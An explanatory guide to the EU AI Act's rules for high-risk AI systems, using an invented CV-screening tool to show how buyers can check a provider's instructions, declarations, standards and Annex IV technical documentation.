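# Reviewing the technical documentation of high-risk AI systems: risk management files, training data and human oversight

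## High-risk AI systems, their suppliers and their buyers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, imposes few duties on most AI systems, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps a surgical robot operate safely. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document how they built the system, what could go wrong with it, which data they used to train it and how people can keep control of it. Buyers can rarely inspect the software itself, so they have to judge it mostly by this documentation.

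### Two routes into the category

The first route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on particular products, including medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product (normally a check by an outside body). A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that detects an obstruction in a lift's doors would qualify, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

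The second route matters more for office software. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area the Act covers only particular uses, and the list is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The listed uses include filtering job applications, scoring a person's creditworthiness, evaluating what students have learned, and pricing life and health insurance. Software that books meeting rooms for the personnel department is not on the list. Other jurisdictions have comparable categories, such as "high-impact" AI in South Korea's framework law.

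The Commission's guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed official interpretation of these rules, but they are still a draft. The consultation closed in July, and by 20 November the Commission had not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The final version will not be legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, nevertheless expect market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as their benchmark. Buyers can reasonably do the same, but should check the current version before relying on a borderline point.

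### Provider and deployer

The Act calls the supplier the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It calls the buyer the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Both definitions are in Article 3, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces that article with the 2026 changes marked.

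The company that sells an AI system may not be its provider. A reseller of another firm's product is a distributor, and the firm whose name is on the product remains the provider. An employer that hires a contractor to build a screening tool and starts using it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer, even though it never sold the tool.

A deployer can also become a provider later. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

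### An invented purchase

The following case is invented, and no real employer, product or data set stands behind its figures. An employer receives 20,000 job applications a year. A careful panel, if it read every one of them, would judge 4,000 of the applicants suitable. The employer is considering a tool that reads CVs and recommends whom to shortlist and whom to reject. Recruiters review its recommendations. Over a year's applications the tool would produce these results:

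| | Tool recommends shortlisting | Tool recommends rejecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 1,800 | 14,200 | 16,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

The tool finds 3,200 of the 4,000 suitable applicants (80%) and wrongly recommends rejecting the other 800. Its recommendation is right for 17,400 of the 20,000 applicants, so a sales presentation could truthfully claim 87% accuracy. A tool that rejected every applicant would be right 80% of the time, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds.

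The employer would struggle to find the 800 among the 15,000 recommended rejections, where they make up roughly one in nineteen. The table can show them only because the case is invented. In a real purchase, nobody has read all 20,000 applications carefully, which is why the employer wants the tool.

### Why the intended purpose decides

Suppose a company sells the same text-sorting software in two versions, one for supplier invoices and one for CVs. Only the CV version is high-risk, because a misjudged CV can lead to a person losing a job, while a misfiled invoice wastes somebody's afternoon. Classifying systems by their intended use is also practical, because a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, when there may be no actual use to examine.

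The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, with its context and conditions, in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. If a provider prohibits use for hiring in its terms of service but shows a recruiter working through a ranked list of candidates on its website, the European Commission considers the exclusion ineffective, because the provider's overall presentation promotes the prohibited use. Any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and the same in all the materials.

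General-purpose assistants make it harder to tell who owes the provider's duties. Suppose an employer sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. If the chatbot's provider presents it as good for practically anything and does not consistently exclude hiring, then under the draft guidelines hiring is part of its intended purpose, and the provider owes the duties that come with a high-risk system. If the provider has properly excluded hiring, the employer has arguably changed the intended purpose and would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It is unsettled how much an employer must do before this happens, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

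None of this affects the hypothetical case, where the provider sells the tool for screening CVs, a use that plainly falls within Annex III. Disputes are more often about whether an exception excludes such a tool.

### Adding a human reviewer, and the exemption

The European Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a hiring tool can be high-risk even if, as providers often point out, it only recommends and a recruiter decides. Having a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system closely resembles the invented tool. It scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who may override it, and it is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

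The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14), so the presence of a reviewer cannot also be a reason to drop that requirement. If a reviewer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, few employers' systems would remain in it, since nearly every employer can say that a person signs off. A recommendation that somebody checks may be less dangerous than an automatic rejection if the checking works, but whether it works is an empirical question.

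There is a real exemption, in Article 6(3), and a buyer will meet providers who rely on it. An Annex III system escapes the category if the provider intends it only for one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
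- a task that merely prepares for an assessment.

Human involvement can matter here only as evidence that the system's task is that small. The provider judges this itself, though the Commission holds that the conditions should be read narrowly.

In recruitment, the distinction is between describing applicants and evaluating them. Software that converts CVs into a common file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, can count as preparatory, but software that scores suitability cannot. In the Commission's examples, a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is exempt, while one that generates the required qualifications itself is high-risk because it influences who can get the job.

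Splitting a product into modules does not help a supplier avoid high-risk classification. If a CV reader that is harmless on its own passes its output to a scoring module, the draft guidelines treat the two as one system.

The exemption cannot apply to the invented tool in any case, because it never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, for instance to predict how well they would perform a task. A tool that sorts applicants into a "reject" pile based on their CVs does this. So if the provider of a CV-ranking tool tells a buyer that the tool is not high-risk, the buyer should ask for the reasoning in writing. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand to see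 the assessment, but a buyer may have to make access to it a condition of the sale.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements themselves.

- Article 9: the provider runs a risk management process throughout the system's life and documents it.
- Article 10: the data used to develop the system must meet quality criteria, including relevance and representativeness.
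- Article 11: the provider draws up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keeps it up to date.
- Article 12: the system automatically logs events while it operates.
- Article 13: the deployer gets instructions for use, and a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output.
- Article 14: people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
- Article 15: the system achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

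Article 10 covers three sets of data, which providers do not always distinguish in their sales material. Training data are the examples the system learns from, which the Act defines as data used to fit its learnable parameters. For a CV-screening tool, these might be past applications and the recruiters' verdicts on them. Providers use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune whatever training did not set, such as the score below which the tool recommends rejection. They use test data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

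The word "independent" matters here. If the invented provider looked at its test results, adjusted the tool and ran the same test again, the test data have in effect become validation data, and the 80% probably makes the tool look better than it is. In medicine and some other fields, "validation" means the final independent check, so it is worth finding out what a provider means by "validation results".

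### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, no provider has to meet Articles 9 to 15 yet. These requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems, which include hiring tools, from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The regulation also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the AI requirements will apply to machinery manufacturers through machinery law instead.

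The legislators say they delayed the rules because the means of complying were late. Providers that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed this deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, one such standard, on quality management, had appeared in the Official Journal. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Under the old date, providers would have had almost no agreed way to show that they complied, though critics may find this a weak reason to leave job applicants without the protection for another sixteen months. The new dates apply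 even if the remaining standards are late.

For the next year, a buyer of a hiring tool who wants the documentation has to obtain it by contract. Data protection and equality law already apply, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

The rule for older systems can prolong this situation far beyond 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model, so one lawful sale before the date also exempts later copies. If the invented provider first sold its tool in June 2027, an employer could buy the same unchanged model in 2029, and the provider would have no obligations for it under Articles 9 to 15. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in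 any event.

The meaning of "significant change" is not entirely clear. Recital 177 of the Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines partly as a change the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment. An older tool may never have had that assessment, so a provider that retrains its model every few months could argue that nothing significant has changed, and an authority could argue the opposite. The employer in the invented case should get early written confirmation of the date the provider first sold this type and model and of every change to its design since then.

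## The documents a buyer receives and what each one proves

Suppose the employer in the invented case asks for the CV-screening tool's documentation, and the provider sends a manual, a signed declaration, a certificate and a link to a web page. The technical documentation, which holds most of the evidence, is missing. The provider may lawfully leave it out, even after the high-risk rules begin to apply. Article 11 obliges the provider to write it for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that member states designate to assess products. The *Article 11* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the wording as amended in July 2026, and nothing in it entitles a buyer to see the technical documentation.

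A deployer has a right only to the information listed in Article 13, which the provider supplies as instructions for use, and must negotiate for anything more. The exception is a deployer that becomes a provider itself, for instance by turning a general-purpose system into a hiring tool. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated version of Article 25 in force since July, which covers this case. The original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and its trade secrets remain legally protected. An employer that converts a chatbot can therefore have a stronger claim to documents than one that buys a finished hiring tool.

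### Seven documents and their weight as evidence

The table describes a hiring tool under the rules that apply from December 2027.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who may see it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Provider; an authority may check it later | Authorities; a buyer by agreement | Whatever its test reports and records can support |
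| Instructions for use | Provider | Provider | Every deployer; the public, through the EU database | Which purpose, performance and limits the provider has committed itself to |
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider | Provider | Authorities; the public, through the EU database | That the provider accepts legal responsibility for compliance |
| CE marking | Provider | Provider | Everyone | That the provider claims to have completed the conformity assessment |
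| EU database entry | Provider | Nobody has to check it before publication | The public | That the provider registered the system, and for which purpose |
| Management-system certificate | Certification body | Certification body, by auditing the organisation | Anyone to whom the provider shows it | That the organisation's procedures met a standard when the auditors looked |
| Model card | Developer of the model | Nobody has to | Usually the public | What the developer chose to publish |

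Of the seven documents, only the technical documentation must contain the test reports themselves, along with the other items in Annex IV of the Act. A short file may meet the legal requirements, because small and medium-sized firms may supply the Annex IV elements in simplified form, on a template that the Commission has to draw up. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to firms that have just outgrown that category. The buyer still needs the same evidence from these firms, because wrongly rejecting a job applicant does the same harm whatever the size of the company that wrote the software.

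The instructions for use have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the minimum contents, which include:

- the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, with the metrics behind it, and the circumstances that could change it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- the human oversight measures;
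- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- the expected lifetime and the maintenance the system needs.

The instructions have to include two items that matter to employers only "when appropriate": the system's performance for particular groups of people, and information about the training, validation and test data. Both seem appropriate for any tool that sorts job applicants, so if the instructions omit them, the employer should ask the provider for its reasons. Providers could also report accuracy selectively. A provider that gave only the tool's 87% accuracy, and left out that the tool misses one suitable applicant in five, would arguably fail the completeness requirement, but the employer would have to notice the omission before it could complain.

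In the EU declaration of conformity, the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give authorities a copy on request. The declaration is worth reading for the standards it lists and the system it identifies. If it covers version 3 and the employer is about to install version 5, the employer needs to know what changed and whether the provider assessed the change.

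Providers of software can apply the CE marking digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the marking. A hiring tool will normally have no such number, because the Act does not provide for an outside check of hiring tools. A buyer used to medical equipment may wrongly assume from the CE marking alone that an independent laboratory was involved.

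The EU database will be useful earlier in the purchase than the other documents. For most Annex III systems, the public entry includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, so an employer could compare competing tools before speaking to a salesperson. Public authorities have to check the database, since Article 26 forbids them to use a high-risk system that they find is unregistered. An entry shows that the provider submitted the information, but the Act does not require anyone to verify the accuracy figures before they are published.

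Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The lower maximum applies to information given to authorities and notified bodies. Incorrect instructions for use breach the provider's main duties, so the higher maximum applies to them. The fine goes to the state, so an employer that wants its money back has to rely on its contract.

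A model card is a short voluntary description of an AI model, with its uses, test results and limits. Cards can be candid and detailed, but they often describe something other than the product on sale. If the invented provider built its tool on another company's language model, that model's card might report results in mathematics and translation and contain nothing about CVs. The provider needs better information than this to meet its own duties. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with its supplier about the information and technical access it will get, except for some free and open-source components. The employer should ask whether that agreement exists, because a provider that knows little about the model inside its product cannot tell its customers much about it.

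### The argument for demanding the file

Buyers have reason to ask for these documents because they have duties of their own. Under Article 26 the employer must use the tool according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor how the tool performs. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds a duty to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system in the workplace. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and under Article 86 people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. Before the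 dates moved, a practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that many deployers dismissed such evidence as "the vendor's job".

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do this assessment, but a private manufacturer would not.

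Instructions for use report conclusions without the evidence for them. Suppose they state that the tool finds 80% of suitable applicants. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to say how many suitable applicants were in the test. If there were 200, sampling error alone makes a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 85% plausible, so an employer with 4,000 suitable applicants a year might lose between 600 and just over 1,000 of them. With 2,000 suitable applicants in the test, the range narrows to roughly 730 to 870. The instructions could give the same 80% in either case. An employer that has to monitor the tool needs to know how many suitable applicants were tested to tell a real decline from random variation.

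Finally, no independent body has examined the evidence for a hiring tool. The provider assesses its own work, and the buyer is the first outsider with a practical interest in whether the evidence is good. By contrast, a hospital buying a device that a notified body has examined can rely on that examination to some extent.

Providers can argue that deployers don't need to see the technical documentation to meet their duties, because the legislators designed those duties to rely on the Article 13 information. Article 26 tells deployers to use that information for their data protection impact assessment, and Article 27 refers to it again for the fundamental rights assessment. This argument seems right about legal compliance, but it doesn't help an employer that has its own reasons to find out whether the 80% is true, such as the good candidates it would lose.

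Trade secrets are the most common objection to sharing the full file. It may describe design choices, data sources and tuning methods that a competitor would pay for, and the buyer may also be talking to that competitor. This is a good reason to withhold source code or the recipe for a training set, but a weak one for withholding the size of a test, its date or the way recruiters labelled the test CVs. Secrecy does not automatically prevail under data protection law either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company invoking trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights. The ruling protects people subject to automated decisions and gives buyers no direct rights.

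Some job applicants already hide text in CVs to influence screening software, and a document listing the tricks that work would help them. The provider can reasonably limit the details of these tricks to a small group, but it can still tell the employer which kinds of manipulation it tested for and how often they succeeded.

From December 2027 a provider must write the file anyway, so showing it to a serious customer adds little cost. Cost is a stronger objection today. A small provider may not have started on its documentation, and a buyer that insists on everything may get text written in a fortnight to satisfy it.

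The most serious objection to requesting the file is that the buyer may be unable to judge it, which is a reason to find a competent reader. A personnel department that receives several hundred pages on data preparation may not understand them and may be reassured by their length. An employer that had evidence of a weakness and went ahead anyway will also find it harder to plead ignorance later. The employer does not need the whole file, though. It can list the claims it relies on, such as the 80%, and ask for the evidence behind each one.

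### What a redacted version can leave out

A provider that agrees to show its documentation will often offer a redacted copy. Suppose the invented provider does this. Its file describes a warning that the tool displays when it may have misread a CV, for example because of an unusual layout, so that a recruiter reads that CV more carefully. The provider leaves the summary of its test results legible but blacks out an appendix listing the test CVs that the tool misread without displaying the warning.

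The employer could read the redacted copy, correctly accept that the tool finds 80% of suitable applicants, and still overrate the warning, because only the appendix shows how often the warning fails. The employer might then tell its recruiters to concentrate on the CVs that carry a warning, and miss many of the 800 suitable applicants among the rest.

The provider may have a sound reason for the omission, since the appendix could contain personal data from real CVs. The risk for the employer is that providers tend to redact records of a control failing, which are embarrassing and often sensitive but also the best evidence of how well the control works. A buyer that accepts a redacted file should at least get a list of what is missing, the reason for each gap, and a written statement from someone who has read the full text that the missing parts would not change the conclusions.

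### Clauses, inspections and reviewers

Most disputes about access depend on what the contract says. Public buyers in Europe can use the EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement, which a Commission-supported network of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version makes the Act's requirements contractual obligations to the buyer, so the supplier must hand over technical documentation as well as instructions for use. It also provides for audits. The clauses leave out ordinary commercial matters such as payment, liability and intellectual property, which the main contract has to settle. They also predate the July 2026 amendments, so a buyer should check every cross-reference to the Act.

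A private employer can borrow from the template. For the CV tool it might ask the provider to promise that:

- the version it delivers is the version it tested, and it will give notice before changing it;
- it will supply the test report behind every performance figure in the instructions and sales material;
- it will give a reviewer chosen by both parties access to the unredacted file;
- the employer may terminate the contract and recover its fees if a documented figure proves materially wrong.

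The right to terminate the contract matters because a right to documents is worth little if bad documents have no consequences. Not every buyer can get these terms. A company with 20,000 applicants a year is a valuable customer for a small provider but a minor one for a large software company, which may offer only its standard contract. Several buyers asking for the same evidence would have more influence and could share the cost of a review.

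Employers often overlook their right to get information from a provider and audit it. When a provider runs the tool on its own servers and processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation makes it a processor, and Article 28 requires the contract to include this right. The audits cover the protection of personal data, not whether the tool picks the right candidates, although where the data came from and who handled them will matter to both questions.

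In a supervised inspection, the provider keeps the file and lets the employer's experts read it on its premises or in a locked online folder, without copying. This addresses most concerns about leaks. It works badly if the experts get only one afternoon with an unfamiliar archive, so the employer should send its questions in advance and agree what notes its experts may take away. A demonstration during the visit can be useful, but the provider chooses the examples, so the employer should bring some CVs of its own.

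An independent reviewer suits a buyer that cannot judge the file itself. The reviewer reads everything under a confidentiality agreement and reports conclusions to the buyer. If the provider pays for the review, selects the reviewer and can edit the report, the report will look much like a sales document. Annex VII of the Act, which governs assessment by notified bodies, contains a sensible list of powers for the reviewer. A notified body can get access to the training, validation and test data, demand further evidence, run its own tests and, in limited cases, examine the trained model. Few buyers will secure all of these powers by contract, but a reviewer with none of them could confirm only that the documents agree with one another.

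### Who assesses conformity

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* describes how the route depends on the type of system. For Annex III points 2 to 8, which include employment, education and credit, the provider follows "internal control". It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs the declaration, without a notified body being involved at any stage.

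For the biometric systems in point 1, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between checking its own system (internal control) and going to a notified body. A provider must go to a notified body if it applied the standards only in part, or if no standards exist and the Commission has not issued common specifications (its own fallback technical rules). The delay in the standards therefore pushes biometric providers towards an outside check until the standards arrive and they can apply them in full.

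AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure of the product law. The European Union amended this rule in July, and the assessment now covers the provider's quality management system as well as the AI requirements. The amendment also clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not by itself require third-party assessment if the product law allows an alternative. Notified bodies under these product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

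A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For now, the Act does not offer that procedure for hiring tools, so a provider that calls its hiring tool "certified under the AI Act" should explain to the buyer who certified what. An outside firm may have done a voluntary review, which could be worth having but would not be a notified-body assessment.

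Defenders of self-assessment point out that compulsory outside assessment takes time and money, which is hardest on small firms, and that Europe does not yet have enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool. A notified body might also do little more than read the same documents. But self-assessment relies more on the authorities' inspections after sale, and member states have been slow to set those authorities up.

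### Harmonised standards and the one that exists

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which evidence can overturn. The presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 only to the extent that a standard, or part of one, covers them, according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies.

EN 18286:2026 was the first of these standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two private European organisations that write them, adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its reference in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard changes rather little for a buyer, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* declares that it "changes everything". It sets out how a provider should run its quality management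 system, and the announcement ties it especially to Article 17, which requires providers to have one.

A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its work, such as approving design changes, testing new versions, keeping records and handling customers' fault reports. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. It addresses them at the level of the organisation. The provider must have a procedure for managing data, but even an excellent procedure does not establish that the CVs behind this tool resembled the employer's applicants or that the tool finds 80% of the suitable ones. The invented provider could comply fully with EN 18286 and still sell a tool that wrongly rejects 800 people a year. The standard should make it more likely that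 someone measured and recorded that number, which helps a buyer who asks for it.

For now, buyers will see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 more often than for EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023, and any organisation that develops or uses AI can seek certification. The organisation defines the scope of its system, assesses its own risks and selects its controls, which it records in a "statement of applicability". EN 18286 instead starts from a provider's legal duties under the AI Act. The Official Journal lists no reference to ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity, though it is evidence of some organisational discipline. The employer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability along with the certificate, because the certified unit may be a data centre in another country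 or a consulting arm that has never worked on the hiring tool.

The other standards in the programme matter more to someone judging a single system, but the Official Journal had listed none of them by October 2026.

| Number | Subject | Article it should support | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Yes |
| 18228 | Risk management | 9 | No |
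| 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | No |
| 18283 | Bias | 10 | No |
| 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | No |
| 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | No |
| 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | No |

A provider that claims "conformity with the European standards" for risk, data or oversight is therefore claiming, at best, to have followed a draft that has no legal effect. That can still be a good sign, because the drafts are more specific than the Act. The employer should ask for the draft's number and date and for the clauses that the provider did not follow.

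The people who write these standards decide a good deal about what counts as adequate data or oversight, and outsiders have complained that they cannot see how. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the decision of 25 November. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested several ways to increase openness, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made public two days later. The Commission has no general power to run private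 organisations, so much of any improvement will depend on how hard it presses them.

A buyer may have to pay to read the standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission has proposed guaranteeing free access to standards developed under EU law, following rulings of the Court of Justice. The proposal would also cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. Until they agree, the buyer can ask the provider to show it the clauses the provider relies on.

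### Colorado's law and the courts

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, gave buyers more than the EU did, at least on paper. It required developers to supply deployers directly with documentation, including summaries of the training data, known limitations, how the developer had evaluated the system, and the information deployers needed for their own impact assessments. Developers could withhold trade secrets. Legislators have since reopened the law, first postponing it from February to June 2026, so a buyer in Colorado should read the current text before relying on any of these duties.

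European law offers another way to obtain documents, but only after harm has occurred. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers software, including AI systems, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the material in an easily understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to comply, or if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

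The directive is of little use in the invented purchase. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. A company cannot claim for a bad purchase, and a rejected applicant's lost salary does not count as damage by itself. A patient injured by a surgical robot, however, could use the directive to obtain technical documentation that the hospital never saw when it bought the machine.

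## What the technical documentation must contain and how to check it

If the employer negotiates access to the CV tool's technical documentation, it may receive several hundred pages. It can check them against Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists in nine parts what the documentation must contain. The text in the European Commission's *Annex IV* is still current, because the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed other annexes but not this one. Annex IV sets a minimum, but providers can skip items that do not apply to their system. For example, a company that sells only software does not need to include photographs of a physical product.

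The fifteenth guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains how a provider should fill in each part. Some of its advice goes further than the Act requires, but it gives a buyer a good idea of what a serious entry looks like.

### Part 1: general description

The provider must give its name, the system's intended purpose, and the version and how it relates to earlier ones. It must also describe the user interface, the hardware and software the system runs on or exchanges data with, and the forms in which it sells the system, such as a download or an online service. The documentation must also include the instructions for use.

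A useful entry for the invented tool might read: "The tool reads CVs in English or German and recommends to recruiters whether to shortlist or reject applicants for office and shop jobs. Recruiters review each recommendation. Version 5 replaces version 4." An entry such as "an intelligent platform for modern hiring" contains no specific claim that the employer could hold the provider to. The employer should ask which jobs and languages the provider assessed the tool for, and which version the provider would deliver.

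AESIA also expects a list of software components, with each one's version number and the date the provider added it. The employer may learn from this list that the tool depends on another company's language model, which the salesperson did not mention.

### Part 2: development and testing

This is the longest part and covers the development method, design, architecture, data sets, human oversight measures, planned changes, testing and cybersecurity.

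When documenting the design, the provider must explain what the system optimises for and which trade-offs it made. A CV tool that learned to predict whom recruiters invited in the past may have learned their habits along with their good judgement. AESIA gives an example of a well-documented trade-off in a system that decides on social aid. To reduce the risk of wrongly refusing a family, the provider accepted slightly more wrongful approvals and recorded the decision. A comparable entry for the CV tool would explain why the provider chose a cut-off that puts 1,800 unsuitable applicants on the shortlist and leaves 800 suitable ones off it. A weak entry would praise the neural network and leave out the cut-off. The employer can ask what the tool learned to predict and who set the cut-off.

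For testing, Annex IV requires logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", along with the metrics used and any potentially discriminatory impacts. According to AESIA, each record should show the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signature. A slide of percentages does not meet this requirement. Because all reports are required, a provider that ran six tests and filed only the best one has not complied. The employer should therefore ask how many tests the provider ran on this version and whether the file includes those with poor results.

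Providers often fill the cybersecurity entry with information about their servers. Secure hosting does not stop applicants from hiding text in their CVs to manipulate a screening system, so a strong entry would also report the provider's tests for this.

### Parts 3 and 4: performance

Part 3 covers what the system can and cannot do. The provider must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the groups on whom deployers will use it. The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, oversight measures and, where appropriate, the input the system needs. AESIA adds that the provider should set minimum acceptable values for its metrics and explain what happens if the system falls below them.

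A provider that knows its tool well could report that it finds 80% of suitable applicants, break that figure down by sex and age group, and state that the tool often misreads CVs with two columns. A claim of "consistently high accuracy for all candidates" suggests that the provider did not check for such weaknesses. Reviewers can ask which applicants the tool serves worst and how the provider found out. A provider that cannot name any group has probably not tested for differences between groups.

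Part 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The invented provider would struggle to defend its choice of accuracy (87%). A better entry would report the share of suitable applicants the tool finds (80%) and the share of its shortlist that is suitable (3,200 of 5,000, or 64%), and explain which matters more to an employer. If the provider writes only that accuracy is the industry's usual metric, the employer can ask how accurate a tool that rejected every applicant would be.

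### Parts 5 to 9: risks, changes, standards and monitoring

Part 5 is a detailed description of the risk management system. The risk management file should be reviewed separately, but the description should already list the wrongful rejection of suitable applicants as a risk and identify who is responsible for it. A flow chart with nothing specific to recruitment is a bad sign. The employer can ask who decided that missing one suitable applicant in five was acceptable, and on what grounds.

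Part 6 records the relevant changes over the system's life. In AESIA's example, an insurer and a bank find that a tool for evaluating employees for promotion is too slow, and its provider speeds it up. The provider's update sheet lists the date, the new version, the customers' comments, each technical change and the rewritten sections of the documentation. AESIA also wants test results from before and after an update. An employer that received only "Bug fixes and performance improvements" would learn almost nothing about the update and would have to ask which tests the provider repeated after each change.

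Part 7 lists the harmonised standards the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Read literally, this would allow a provider to list EN 18286, the only such standard in the Official Journal by October 2026, and leave out the description. The employer should not accept this, because EN 18286 covers quality management, while the description concerns the requirements on risk, data, oversight and the rest. A strong entry goes through Articles 9 to 15 one by one and names the standard, draft or in-house method used to meet each. The employer can ask the provider for this breakdown.

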